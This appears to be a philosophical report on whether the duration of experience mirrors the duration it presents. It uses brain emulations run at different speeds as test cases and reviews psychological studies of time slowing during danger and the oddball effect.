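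One of his examples seems to concern absolute length. He asks readers to imagine hearing a singer hold a long note, and to ask how long their experience of it lasted. The natural answer is that it lasted as long as the note seemed to. On that answer, if the note seemed to last ten seconds, the experience lasted ten seconds, so duration mirroring appears to follow.

Phillips rejects that result because of what people report after accidents. A climber who falls for one second may say that the fall seemed to last much longer, perhaps ten seconds. If her experience presented ten seconds, then on his view it would have to last ten seconds, and it would continue for nine seconds after she hit the ground, even if the impact knocked her out. Phillips finds this incredible, and he avoids it by denying that experience presents absolute durations. He says that people instead perceive how long events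 last relative to their own stream of thought. The climber's thoughts race, so the fall seems long compared with them. In the interviews he cites, 78 per cent of people who had believed they were about to die reported that time had altered, and 68 per cent reported faster thoughts.

In his thesis, Phillips supports the restriction with an analogy from size. Alice might wake in a room where everything except her body is a quarter of its usual size, or she might wake four times as large in an unchanged room. Phillips argues that the two situations would look the same to her, so vision presents how large things are relative to her body, not their size in metres. He makes a parallel argument about time, using the case of a brain whose activity someone replays at a different speed.

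With that restriction, the answer about the singer no longer supports duration mirroring, because a listener whose hearing and thinking took a tenth of the usual time would presumably give the same answer. Foster's claim of an exact match in real time therefore needs support from something other than introspection. If introspection supports any of the four claims, it supports those about simultaneity and order, and the weaker claim that events that seem longer take longer to experience.

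## What each claim predicts when an emulation changes speed

Introspection gives duration mirroring little support, and human brains never change speed enough to test it. An emulation could run at almost any speed, so we can work out what each claim in the mirroring principle implies about fast and slow hearings of the same note.

The simplest case is an emulation in a simulated world that no signal enters or leaves during the run. The computer simulates the listener's brain along with the piano, the room and the clock on the wall, so when the operator changes the speed, everything she perceives changes speed with her. An emulation listening to a real piano would be a harder case, because the music would stay at the same speed while she sped up or slowed down.

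### One note at three speeds

The clock time that an episode takes follows from the formulas for simulated time, S = n × d, and the speed factor, r = S / T. Rearranging the second gives T = S / r, and substituting n × d for S gives:

T = n × d / r

The emulated pianist's two-second note takes 20,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds each. The computer could run those steps at different speeds:

| Speed factor | Clock time | Time on the simulated clock |
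|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 s | 2 s |
| 1,000 | 2 ms | 2 s |
| 0.001 | 2,000 s (about 33 minutes) | 2 s |

On the step-indexed view, the note seems equally long to the listener in all three runs. Some figures in this literature are much larger than a speed factor of 1,000. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that electronic circuits can change their internal states billions of times faster than neurons react.

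Now assume that an experience lasts exactly as long as the computation that produces it. If A is any event in the simulation, D(A) is its presented duration and d(A) is the clock duration of the experience of it, the step-indexed view gives:

d(A) = D(A) / r

This is ratio mirroring with the constant k equal to 1/r. If a C seems to last one second and a G seems to last two, the hearings take one and two milliseconds in the fast run, and 1,000 and 2,000 seconds in the slow run. The G takes twice as long to hear as the C at every speed. The intervals between the starts of the hearings shrink or stretch by the same factor, so hearings that begin together still begin together and an earlier hearing still comes first. A uniform change of speed therefore preserves simultaneity, order and ratio mirroring. Duration mirroring requires k = 1, so it holds only when r = 1.

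### Four propositions that cannot all be true

The conflict over duration mirroring involves three other propositions, named below to make it easy to follow what happens when someone denies one of them.

- *Sameness*: running the same computation produces the same experience at any speed.
- *Absolute durations*: experience presents events as lasting definite lengths of time, such as two seconds by an ordinary clock.
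- *Duration mirroring*: if a note seems to last two seconds, the hearing of it lasts two seconds.
- *Temporal identity*: an experience lasts as long as the physical process that realises it.

Philosophers have defended each of these claims, but the argument that they conflict, as set out here, is original. Suppose the note seems to last two seconds at normal speed, as the absolute durations claim allows. By sameness, it also seems to last two seconds at r = 1,000, so by duration mirroring, the hearing lasts two seconds. But the computation that realises the hearing takes two milliseconds, so by temporal identity, the hearing lasts two milliseconds. At r = 0.001, the same reasoning implies that the hearing lasts both two seconds and about 33 minutes.

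The contradiction doesn't depend on extreme speeds. At r = 1.1 the hearing would have to last both 2 seconds and about 1.8 seconds. Denying any one of the propositions removes the contradiction, but each denial gives a different account of the fast run:

| Proposition denied | How long the note seems at r = 1,000 | How long the hearing lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sameness | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Absolute durations | Longer or shorter than other events, but no definite number of seconds | 2 ms |
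| Duration mirroring | 2 s | 2 ms |
| Temporal identity | 2 s | 2 s |

### If speed changes the experience

Someone who denies sameness can say that a note heard in two milliseconds also seems to last two milliseconds. But the listener's speech is part of the simulation, so if a friend in the simulated room asks how long the note lasted, the same simulated neurons move the same simulated lips, and she says "about two seconds" at every speed. She also taps along with the beat at the same simulated moments. Her reports would be the same whether her experience stayed the same or shrank a thousandfold, so we can't tell from them which happened.

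A supporter of sameness can still ask whether the listener could miss such a large change. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea that a mind's material does not matter by imagining a brain that switches between a neural circuit and a silicon circuit that does the same job. If the two circuits produced different colour experiences, colours would change before the person's eyes without her noticing. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Chalmers's arguments only to support the claim about material, but a similar case is possible for speed. An operator could alternate between r = 1 and r = 1,000 every few bars. If apparent length followed clock time, the melody would seem to shrink to a thousandth of its length and then expand again, while a listener attending closely to the rhythm went on believing that it was steady.

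Someone who denies sameness would expect her to notice nothing, because the processes she uses to compare her experiences speed up and slow down with everything else. But the denial has a serious problem. Her beliefs about how long things seem to her would be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and neither she nor anyone else could find this out from what she says or does.

Mogensen examines the case for treating runs at different speeds as equivalent. In his example, tiny probes record all the neural activity in the life of a woman named Simone, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate her life at various speeds. Some runs take less than an hour and others take decades. He grants for the sake of argument that the same experiences occur each time. He objects to the further claim that the good and bad experiences in each life add up to the same amount of welfare, but his objections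 also bear on what "the same experience at any speed" could mean.

Mogensen objects to the argument that the runs are the same because Simone could not tell them apart. He points out that to compare two extended experiences in this way, we have to decide which moments correspond. If we match moments by the clock, the runs are easy to tell apart, because half an hour after the start one Simone might be middle-aged and another newborn. If we match them by stage of the simulation, the runs are indistinguishable, but Mogensen thinks this choice already assumes that subjective time is what counts.

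Requiring only that the moments can be matched in some way would be too lenient. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. If we pair each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 2t of the longer one, every pair matches, although the longer pain lasts twice as long.

A step-indexed theorist can accept this example, because if the two pains occur at the same speed, the longer one takes twice as many steps. The theorist also has a reason to match Simone's lives by stage. Her perceptions, memories and expectations are all the same at corresponding stages, whereas they are usually unrelated at the same clock time. But this similarity between moments does not show that the clock time between them makes no difference to how long the whole experience seems.

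A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, goes through a sequence of configurations, but the model doesn't represent how long it spends in each one. If a mind is a computation of this kind, its speed seems irrelevant. Mogensen replies that critics of computational theories of mind regard the omission of time as a defect in the model. Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, for example, argued that an adequate account of mental processes has to describe how they unfold in time as well as which ones occur. Defenders of computational theories answered that we can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Mogensen concludes that we should presume that any model of consciousness that leaves out time is incomplete.

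This weakens an argument for sameness but does little to show that sameness is false, because a model can leave out something that makes no difference to how an experience seems. Someone who denies sameness needs a reason to think that clock speed does make a difference.

One possible reason is that timing is part of the computation. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, discuss an argument by O'Ritchie and Klein that in real-time computing, getting the timing right is part of the task. A controller that inflates an airbag a second after the crash has failed, even if it went through the right steps. On this view, runs at different speeds can be different computations, so sameness would not apply to them. Campero and colleagues think this would require a richer definition of computation but would not rule out conscious computers.

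In a sealed emulation, however, the computation has no outside events to keep up with. The listener's brain has to keep pace only with her simulated world, and it does so at every speed. Someone who appeals to real-time computing to deny that her experience stays the same across speeds would have to claim that consciousness requires a particular pace in ordinary seconds, even when nothing outside the computer imposes one.

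Extremely slow runs make that claim more tempting. Campero and colleagues repeat a question from Derek Shiller about a computer that takes a thousand years per clock cycle and sits motionless for centuries. If each step of the emulation took a thousand years, the two-second note would take 20 million years, and many people would doubt that anyone was hearing it. Even if they are right, consciousness might exist only within some range of speeds, with speed making no difference inside that range. In that case, the contradiction between the four propositions would still arise at any speed in the range other than r = 1.

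One could also claim that some process essential to consciousness cannot change speed. *The Subject in Subjective Time* considers this and concludes that physical limits, such as the speed of light, might cap how fast a mind can run but would not limit how slowly it can run. A slow run is enough to produce the contradiction.

### If experience presents no seconds

Phillips denies that experience presents absolute durations, so he can accept the other three propositions about a sealed emulation that runs at a constant speed. On his view, the note seems long or short relative to other events and to the listener's stream of thought. In the fast run, the note, the other events and her thoughts all take a thousandth of their usual time, so the relations between them stay the same. She hears the note for only two milliseconds, but this doesn't violate duration mirroring, because nothing in her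 experience presents the note as lasting two seconds.

On this view, the note seems equally long in every run only in the sense that it stands in the same relations to everything else in the listener's experience, and there is no further fact about how many seconds it seemed to last.

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, gives a different reason to doubt that the apparent length of an event is a length in seconds. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. Any tone seems as long to Slowly as a tone twice its length seems to Quickly. Both are in their normal states, and Lee sees no need to say that either is misperceiving. But if both perceive the same tone accurately and it still seems longer to one than to the other, its length in seconds cannot fully explain how long it seems. Lee suggests that they may perceive the tone's length in relation to processes in their own brains, such as an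 internal clock. In an emulation, that clock would tick the same number of times during the note at every speed.

A defender of this position has to explain why people seem to perceive seconds. A drummer can keep to sixty beats a minute without a metronome, and most people can tell a one-second tone from a five-second one without hearing them side by side. Perhaps people learn which lengths, relative to their own mental processes, correspond to which clock readings. An emulation that learned this in its simulated world would label lengths correctly by that world's clock at any constant speed. Changes of speed during a run are more difficult for the position, because Phillips still accepts that experiences match what they present in relative duration.

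### If a short experience can present a long note

Lee denies duration mirroring. In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* he argues that evidence about how the brain represents time supports his atomic view, on which a temporal experience has no shorter experiences as parts. *Subjective Duration* outlines the argument. Scientists who model the brain's timing processes assume that these processes start with an input in which time stands for time, such as a pattern of stimulation on the retina that changes as the scene changes. The brain then compares or combines the stages of this input and produces a signal that represents the whole interval at once. Lee thinks this final signal realises the experience.

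Suppose the listener's brain contains a counter that adds one for every simulated millisecond of the note. When the note ends, the counter is at 2,000, whether the computer took two seconds or two milliseconds to simulate the note. If the count determines how long the note seems, the note seems the same length at every speed.

Lee's atoms take some time to occur, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Temporal Consciousness* points out. Suppose that in a human brain an atom takes a tenth of a second and presents half a second of music. It would take a tenth of a millisecond in the fast run and 100 seconds in the slow run, but it would present the same half-second in both. The slow case may seem strange, because the process would run for 100 seconds without any part of it being an experience of a shorter stretch of music.

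A theorist can deny duration mirroring without accepting the atomic view. Lee treats matches in order and in duration as optional additions to the extensional model. An extensional theorist can therefore say that the experience of the note has parts in the right order and proportions but lasts only two milliseconds.

The main problem concerns what the listener believes about her own experience. If asked how long her hearing of the note lasted, she will say it lasted as long as the note, about two seconds. By the clock beside the computer, she is wrong by a factor of a thousand. This seems a clear example of the kind of mistake about our own experience that Phillips counts against his opponents' views.

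A possible answer is that she means something different by "second". She learned the word from clocks in her simulated world, so her seconds may be seconds of simulated time, which would make her answer correct. This suggests a version of duration mirroring in which both the note and the hearing last two seconds of simulated time. That version would hold in every sealed run, however fast or uneven, but only because the steps that produce the hearing always represent about two seconds of brain activity. In Dennett's terms, simulated time belongs to the time represented, whereas the mirroring principle is about the time of representing.

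### If the experience outlasts the computation

In *Experience and Time: A Metaphysical Approach*, Builes and Impagnatiello call temporal identity the Temporal Identity Principle and note that Lee endorses it. On their version, every phenomenal property (a feature of what it is like to have an experience) is present over the same interval as its physical correlate.

Physicalists who think an experience is its physical correlate must accept the principle, because one thing cannot last two different lengths of time. Others think the physical correlate *grounds* the experience, meaning that the experience exists in virtue of it. They are not logically committed to the principle, but Builes and Impagnatiello think it is natural for them too. For example, a party exists in virtue of what the guests are doing, and it lasts exactly as long as they are doing it.

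According to Builes and Impagnatiello, the most plausible way to reject the principle is dualism, on which experiences are something beyond the physical processes that laws of nature connect them to. An experience could happen at the end of the physical process or after it. One might argue that it has to, if the process causes the experience and causes come before their effects. Builes and Impagnatiello doubt this argument because causes and effects may be simultaneous.

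To preserve duration mirroring in the fast run, the laws would have to stretch the hearing by a factor of 1,000. Delaying it would not be enough, because a hearing that began late but still took two milliseconds would violate the principle just as much. The consequences of stretching are hard to accept. Suppose the computer runs at r = 1,000 for one hour of clock time and then someone destroys it. It has computed 1,000 hours of the listener's life. If her experiences occur one after another and each lasts as long as it seems to, they will continue for another 999 hours, or more than 40 days, after the computer is gone. Alternatively, her experiences might overlap, so that she hears hundreds of different passages of music at once, although no moment of her life seems like that to her. Phillips rejected a smaller version of this result in the case of the falling climber.

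In the slow run, the experience would have to be shorter than the computation. The hearing would take two seconds of clock time, but the computer would complete only 20 of the note's 20,000 steps in that time. *The Subject in Subjective Time* describes a similar problem with a slowed-down conversation. If the mind's functions slow down and experience does not, someone could experience talking to you before the conversation takes place.

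Builes and Impagnatiello also propose a weaker principle, the Temporal Inclusion Principle, on which an experience's physical correlate must occur during the experience. They support it with the idea that two people who are physically identical throughout an interval have the same experiences during it. Under this principle, the hearing could last two seconds in the fast run, since the two milliseconds of computation could fall within that time. It could not last two seconds in the slow run, because the computation takes longer than that.

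Suppose two identical computers both run slowly, and someone switches one of them off after 20 steps, which take two seconds. The computers are physically the same during those two seconds. If the listener on the computer that keeps running has heard the whole note by then, the other listener must have too, although her computer never simulated the rest of it. A dualist who wants to save duration mirroring at every speed therefore has to reject the weaker principle as well.

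The hearing lasts two milliseconds of clock time even if it also lasts two seconds in a separate phenomenal time. Appealing to phenomenal time therefore doesn't save duration mirroring as a claim about clock time.

### When the speed changes during the run

In the cases so far, the speed has been the same throughout the run. Now suppose the listener hears a C and then a G, each of which fills one second of simulated time, or 10,000 steps. Suppose also that the computer can change speed, stop, or work on the segments in a different order.

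The table shows which claims a step-indexed theorist can keep in each case. It assumes temporal identity and that the listener still has the experience of a one-second C followed immediately by a one-second G. Durations include only the time when she is having the experience. Anyone who denies absolute durations can ignore the last column.

| Schedule | Clock time of the hearings | Simultaneity | Order | Ratio | Duration |
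|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both notes at r = 1 | C for 1 s, then G for 1 s | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| Both notes at r = 1,000 | C for 1 ms, then G for 1 ms | keep | keep | keep | give up |
| C at r = 1, G at r = 0.5 | C for 1 s, then G for 2 s | keep | keep | give up | give up |
| One-hour pause halfway through the C, with no experience during it | C for 0.5 s, a gap of 1 hour, C for 0.5 s, then G for 1 s | give up | keep | keep | keep |
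| The same pause, with the experience continuing through it | C for 1 hour and 1 s, then G for 1 s | keep | keep | give up | give up |
| G computed before C, both at r = 1 | G for 1 s, then C for 1 s | give up | give up | keep | keep |

When the C runs at r = 1 and the G at r = 0.5, the two notes contain the same amount of simulated time, so on the step-indexed view they seem equally long. But the G takes twice as long to hear, so ratio mirroring fails.

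Even the weaker claim that longer-seeming events take longer to experience can fail in this way. If the C filled 1.5 seconds of simulated time and the G still filled one, the C would seem longer, but hearing it would take 1.5 seconds of real time and hearing the G would take two. The longer-seeming of two notes takes less real time to hear whenever the emulation runs faster during that note by a larger factor than the note is longer in simulated time.

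Denying absolute durations doesn't help Phillips here, because the conflict concerns relative duration. Limiting the match to unified stretches of about half a second doesn't help him either, because an operator can change the speed between two notes that each last a tenth of a second.

He could say that the G seems twice as long as the C, although the listener judges them equal. At a constant speed, denying sameness made her wrong about every length by the same factor, so her comparisons were still correct. Here she would be wrong about which of two neighbouring notes seemed longer, and if the speed kept changing she would make such mistakes throughout her life. That would be awkward for Phillips in particular, since he objects to theories on which our experience systematically misleads us.

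Uneven running also happens in practice, because computers rarely spend exactly the same time on every step. A step in which many simulated neurons fire may take longer to compute than one in which few do, so an emulation could run more slowly during a loud chord than during the silence after it. If ratio mirroring and temporal identity are both true, the chord would then seem longer, relative to the silence, than it would on a computer that ran evenly.

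### A pause inside a note

A pause raises the question of what happens to the experience while the computer is stopped. Suppose the computer stops halfway through the C and an operator restarts it an hour later. The simulated clock doesn't move during that hour, so the listener hears an unbroken note and says it lasted a second. Campero and colleagues quote Shiller's version of the problem, in which the pause lasts 1,000 years and the question is whether the experience stretches over that time or the subject feels nothing.

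If there is no experience during the pause, the note is heard in two half-second pieces an hour apart. The pieces still add up to one second, so ratio and duration mirroring hold. But the end of the first piece and the start of the second seem to coincide when they do not, which violates simultaneity mirroring. If the experience continues through the pause, there is no gap, but half of the note takes an hour to hear and the other half takes half a second.

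Some theorists would say that the gap makes no difference to how things seem. *A physical approach to qualia and the emergence of conscious observers* (2022) defines one experience as immediately following another when nothing else is experienced between them, however much objective time passes. It also measures subjective time by the number of experiences that occur, so a pause adds no subjective time because no experiences occur during it.

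We can't tell from temporal identity alone which account of the pause is correct, because we first need to know what physically realises the experience. If it is the change from one state to the next, the experience stops when the changes stop. If it is the state itself, the experience could persist for as long as the computer's memory holds that state. Mogensen describes a similar possibility for human perception, in which consciousness works like a modern display screen that holds each image until the next one replaces it.

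The choice also affects runs that never seem to pause. At r = 0.001, the computer has 100 milliseconds of clock time for each step. A slow computer might need all of that time to calculate the step, while a faster one might finish in 0.1 milliseconds and then wait. Suppose that experience occurs only while a computer is calculating. On the faster computer, the experience of the two-second note then consists of 20,000 pieces of 0.1 milliseconds each, which add up to two seconds spread over 33 minutes. Duration mirroring would be true of the faster computer but not the slower one, although both complete the same steps on the same schedule.

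Phillips could say that a pause ends one unified stretch of experience and begins another, as dreamless sleep does. But the computer might stop in the middle of one of the half-second stretches he considers fundamental, and on his view, what someone experiences at an instant depends on the stretch around it, including what comes next.

Builes and Impagnatiello argue against views on which consciousness depends on the future in this way. In their example, you and a perfect duplicate stare at identical red walls in separate rooms, and a bomb destroys your duplicate's room just after noon. They think your duplicate is clearly conscious at noon, since nothing unusual has happened in that room yet. They conclude that whether someone is conscious now cannot depend entirely on what happens later.

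If an emulation is paused, the later event can be arbitrarily far in the future. Suppose two computers run the same emulation and both stop partway through a half-second stretch. A thousand years later, someone restarts one and scraps the other. If what the listeners experienced just before the stop depends on how the stretch ends, it may depend on what someone does a thousand years later. Phillips could say that both listeners were conscious but had different experiences, though the difference would still come entirely from the later event. The same difficulty arises for Lee's atoms if the computer stops before an atom is complete.

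### Computing the end before the beginning

A computer cannot skip straight to the G, because the state of the listener's brain when the G starts depends on what happened during the C. One solution is to run the whole episode in order, store the state at step 10,000, and later use it to compute the G again, this time before the C. Another is to guess the state, compute the G from that guess, and then compute the C and check whether it ends in the guessed state. A correct guess about a whole brain would be extremely unlikely, but not impossible.

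In both cases the G segment begins from a state that contains traces of a C. The listener therefore hears the G as coming after a C, although the computer has not yet simulated the C in this run. Her situation resembles that of James's newly created man. If the whole run produces an experience of a C followed by a G, order mirroring is false.

Step-indexed time doesn't commit anyone to that conclusion, since it is a view only about how long experiences seem. A supporter of step-indexed time can keep order mirroring by denying that the reordered run produces an experience of a C followed by a G. An extensional theorist has some reason to deny this, because on the extensional model the hearing of the C and the hearing of the G must be parts of one continuous stretch. Dennett would have no such reason, since he allows the two orders to differ. The reordered run therefore counts against order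 mirroring only if sameness covers the order of the computer's work as well as its speed.

The reordered run may not be the same computation. Campero and colleagues describe a common requirement for performing a computation, which is that the system would also have given the right results for other inputs. A device that produces 9 when given 3 × 3 is not multiplying unless it would also get other products right. If the computer guesses the state at the start of the G and never checks the guess, the G segment would have been the same even if the C had been different, so the run fails this requirement.

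If the computer checks its guess and recomputes the G whenever the guess was wrong, a different C would eventually have led to a different G, so the run as a whole meets the requirement. But the computer would also produce G segments that it later discards. Someone who thinks a G segment is conscious as soon as the computer runs it would have to say that those discarded hearings occurred too, and that in each the listener remembered a C that was never part of the finished run.

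## Emulations that perceive the outside world

In a sealed run, the music changes speed along with the listener. If an emulation hears a real piano through a microphone, the piano's speed stays the same when her brain runs faster or slower. People may come close to this condition when they think they are about to die, since survivors of falls and crashes often report that the world went into slow motion. The climber whose one-second fall seemed to last ten seconds is an apparent counterexample to duration mirroring. Phillips responds by denying that experience presents absolute durations.

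### What the climber compares the fall with

Even if we perceive durations without perceiving them in units, duration mirroring still requires a ten-second experience of the fall. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke holds that we see a table as having a certain width, but not as having it in inches or centimetres. If we perceive time in the same way, the fall seems to last some duration D, which is the same length of time whether we call it ten seconds or three heleks (a helek is a Hebrew unit of three and a third seconds). Phillips therefore has to hold that experience does not present the fall as having any such length.

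That leaves only relations between events. One sound can seem longer than another, but the climber reports that everything around her slowed down, so nothing she sees can serve as a normal-speed comparison. She might compare the fall with the moments just before it, but Phillips thinks the naive view should avoid this answer, because the experience of the fall would then have to last much longer than the experience of those moments.

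His solution is that waking people also think, imagine and remember while they perceive, and these activities take time. The climber is therefore aware of the fall as lasting as long as a certain amount of thinking. If her thoughts speed up, more of them fit into the fall. By the mirroring principle, her experience must then last as long as a great deal of thinking does. One second is long enough if she did that much thinking in it.

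Phillips appeals to memory to explain why the climber talks of ten seconds. People learn roughly how much they think, and how much happens around them, in a second. Suppose the climber normally has three thoughts a second and has thirty during the fall. If she goes by her usual rate of thought, she judges that ten seconds passed and that the world slowed down. She could instead go by how quickly things usually fall, and judge that one second passed and that her mind sped up.

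Survivors of falls often say both that the fall seemed slow and that their minds seemed fast, and it is hard to see why they would if experience presented absolute durations. If a survivor had thirty thoughts in what seemed like ten seconds, that would be her ordinary rate, so her mind should not seem fast. If she had them in what seemed like one second, that would be unusually many, but then the fall should not seem slow. Someone who believes in absolute durations could answer that one of the two judgements is an afterthought. Phillips's explanation has the advantage of deriving both from the same experience.

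### The evidence from danger

*Slow time perception can be learned* (Buckley 2014) lists four possible explanations for these reports: under extreme stress the senses record more data, the brain samples more of it, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores it more densely. Phillips's account falls under faster processing.

The best-known reports come from two studies of survivors by Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti. According to *Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila 2012), 75 per cent of the 85 people in the 1976 study said that time had slowed down, and 68 per cent said that their thoughts had sped up. In the 1977 study of 101 people, the figures were 72 and 61 per cent. The higher figures that Phillips cites, 78 and 68 per cent, cover only the 59 people in the later study who had believed they were about to die. Of the other 42, 63 per cent said that time had slowed down.

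Noyes and Kletti found that people generally described the two changes together. One survivor said that thinking had sped up so much that "my movements, in relation to them, seemed extremely slow". This is close to Phillips's theory. But these are memories of terrifying events, and some of the claims are extravagant. One driver said that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes, a stretch of about a hundredfold. Arstila doubts that we should take such numbers literally, though he thinks they indicate a large change in the experience.

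Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007), in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, tested whether danger works like a slow-motion camera, in which case frightened people should see finer detail in time. Each volunteer wore a forearm display that alternated a digit with its negative image. When the alternation is too fast, the two images fuse and the digit disappears. The researchers measured the shortest cycle at which each volunteer could still read the digit, then set the display's cycle six milliseconds shorter. The volunteers then fell backwards for 31 metres into a net, which took 2.49 seconds.

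Seven volunteers also used a stopwatch to estimate the length of the fall. After watching someone else fall and imagining their own drop, they gave an average of 2.17 seconds. After falling themselves, they gave 2.96 seconds, 36 per cent longer. If their vision had sped up by that much, they should have scored about 79 per cent on reading the digits, but they did no better than people tested on the ground. Stetson and colleagues concluded that time slows down only in recollection, and suggested that frightening events leave richer memories, which make the events seem longer afterwards.

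The result counts against the camera model but not against Phillips, who objects that how long an event seems to last need not depend on how finely the senses divide time. On his account the climber thinks faster without seeing any faster, so he would expect the volunteers to fail the test. The test does not support his account over the memory explanation, because both are compatible with unchanged vision and longer estimates.

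An older experiment is harder to explain by memory. In 1961, Langer, Wapner and Werner asked people to judge when five seconds had passed while a platform carried them towards a precipice or away from it. Those moving towards the edge judged the time to be up after 3.37 seconds, and those moving away after 4.22 seconds. They judged the interval as it passed, so a richer memory of it afterwards cannot explain the difference. If they were judging by the amount of thinking they had done, faster thinking would make them stop earlier. But the difference was only about 20 per cent, and Phillips cites no measure of how fast they were thinking.

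Other findings suggest that fear does not reliably make time seem longer. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports experiments with the results its title states. *The mind's clock in sport* includes a study by Campbell and Bryant in which novice skydivers who felt more fear remembered the jump as longer, while those who felt more excitement remembered it as shorter. Excitement presumably speeds up thinking too, so Phillips needs to explain why it would have the opposite effect.

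Arstila would set the skydivers aside because he thinks estimating how long something lasted is different from experiencing the world in slow motion. The skydivers were also estimating an interval of about half an hour, whereas accidents take seconds. He agrees with Phillips that the world seems slow because the mind has sped up, but proposes that sudden activity in a brainstem system that releases norepinephrine causes the speed-up. On Mogensen's reading, Phillips thinks people notice the change through direct awareness of their own thoughts, while Arstila thinks they notice it indirectly, for instance because they can shift attention or start a new action more often than usual as events unfold.

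Arstila treats danger as a special case, whereas Phillips wants a general theory of how people perceive duration. Phillips applies his theory to findings that psychologists usually explain with an internal clock, which produces pulses and measures an interval by counting them. Fever, stimulant drugs and trains of clicks all make intervals seem longer, supposedly because they speed up the clock. Phillips suggests that they may speed up thinking instead, and cites a finding that clicks also make people faster at arithmetic. Boredom is a problem for the general theory, because time drags for bored people even though their thoughts don't speed up. Arstila can say that boredom and danger make time seem slower for different reasons.

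### The oddball effect

The oddball effect concerns the length of one event relative to another, so Phillips cannot answer it just by denying absolute durations. Participants watch a series of identical items with one different item among them, and say whether the odd one seemed longer or shorter than the rest. In an experiment by Tse and colleagues that Phillips describes, a red circle shown for 800 milliseconds seemed to last as long as black circles shown for 1,050 milliseconds each.

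If the circles seem to last equally long, ratio mirroring requires the experiences of them to last equally long. Phillips quotes an objection from Lee's 2009 doctoral thesis that the experience of the red circle would then have to outlast the circle itself, and every later experience would start late. If each oddball added a delay of 250 milliseconds, the viewer would be ten seconds behind the screen after forty oddballs.

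Phillips replies that the experiences of the black circles may be shorter than the circles. Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007), in *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*, suggest that the brain responds less strongly to repeated items, so the repeats seem shorter than they are. If so, seeing a black circle and seeing the red one might each take about 800 milliseconds, and the viewer would never fall behind. Phillips does not discuss one consequence of this answer. If experience is continuous and the experience of a black circle lasts 250 milliseconds less than the circle, something else must fill that time, so the blank interval between circles should seem longer than it is. An experimenter could check this. The cause of the oddball effect is still unclear, according to *The perceived duration of expected events*, and other studies have cast doubt on how much predictability shortens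 perceived duration.

Phillips also considers whether the unexpected item sets off a burst of thinking, which would make the oddball seem longer in the same way as the fall. However, Pariyadath and Eagleman found that pictures of sharks, spiders and guns stretched time by about 10 per cent, and neutral pictures by 11. If a burst of thinking caused the effect, the alarming pictures ought to have stretched time more.

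Pariyadath and Eagleman also asked whether an oddball slows down everything else in experience. They illustrated the camera model with a slow-motion film of a police car leaping off a ramp, in which the car stays in the air longer, its siren drops in pitch and its lights flash more slowly. In their first experiment, an odd photograph among repeated ones seemed to last about 12 per cent longer to six participants. In two further tests, with six people each, they played a beep with each photograph or made it flicker. The odd photograph's beep did not sound lower, and its flicker did not look slower. In *Subjective Duration*, Lee cites this work as showing that an auditory oddball leaves a visual flicker unchanged, but the oddball was a picture. The pitch result is weak evidence about time because, as Pariyadath and Eagleman acknowledge, the inner ear fixes pitch separately.

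The flicker result suggests another argument against ratio mirroring, one original to this report. A picture that flickers ten times a second for half a second contains five flashes. Suppose it seems 12 per cent longer than its neighbours but still seems to flash five times at the usual rate. An experience that matched this would have to last 12 per cent longer but consist of five parts, each no longer than before, which is impossible. The argument is not conclusive, because the participants judged length in one experiment and flicker in another. To test it properly, an experimenter would need to ask the same viewer about length, flicker rate and the number of flashes.

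### A real tone at other speeds

These human cases make it easier to see what would happen to an emulation that perceives the outside world. The example that follows is original. A microphone passes a real one-second tone to the emulation's simulated ear as the sound arrives, and each step of the simulation represents 0.1 milliseconds. The tone fills a different amount of simulated time at each speed:

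| Speed factor | Simulated time during the tone | Steps | Half-second windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 10,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 s | 100,000 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 10 ms | 100 | 1/50 |

The windows are Phillips's basic units of experience. The table is based on the assumption that their length depends on how fast the brain works, so at r = 10 each window takes 50 milliseconds of clock time.

At r = 10, the vibrations of the tone would reach the simulated ear at a tenth of their usual rate, so an A at 440 hertz would arrive as a rumble at 44 hertz. At r = 0.01 it would arrive at 44,000 hertz, far above the range of human hearing. The software has to correct the pitch if the emulation is to hear the same note at every speed.

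Without such corrections, length, pitch and flicker would all change together for her, as in the film of the police car. She would also pass the test that the falling volunteers failed. Mogensen says a flickering light starts to look steady to humans at about 60 flashes a second. With a fast enough camera, the emulation at r = 10 could see flicker up to about 600 flashes a second. Her perception speeds up as well as her thinking, whereas on Phillips's account only the climber's thinking does.

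On the step-indexed view, the tone at r = 10 seems as long as a ten-second tone seemed at normal speed. Phillips would give nearly the same answer for a different reason. During the tone she does as much thinking as she used to do in ten seconds, so relative to her thoughts it seems ten times as long as it did before. If asked just after being sped up how long the tone lasted, she would probably say about ten seconds. If she knew it had lasted one second, she would say her mind was racing.

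The two views can still differ over how long the hearing lasts. On the naive view it lasts one second of clock time, because the hearing takes its timing from the tone, which lasts one second. A step-indexed theorist who thinks that an experience lasts as long as the process that realises it will also say one second. If she also thinks that experience presents definite lengths, she must say that a one-second hearing presents a ten-second tone, and so give up duration mirroring. A step-indexed theorist who measures the hearing itself in simulated time will say that it lasts ten seconds, which preserves the match only by changing what "lasts" means. Phillips need not give up duration mirroring or redefine "lasts", because he denies that the tone seems to last ten seconds in any absolute sense.

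The slow run is more awkward for Phillips. At r = 0.01 the tone lasts ten milliseconds of simulated time, so both views imply that it seems very brief, like a click. But the experience of a click may outlast the click. Phillips mentions lightning, which lasts about fifty microseconds but arguably seems to last about as long as the sound of a heartbeat, because a visual impression persists after the light has gone. If hearing the click takes a tenth of a second of simulated brain activity, then at r = 0.01 it takes ten seconds of clock time, ten times as long as the tone.

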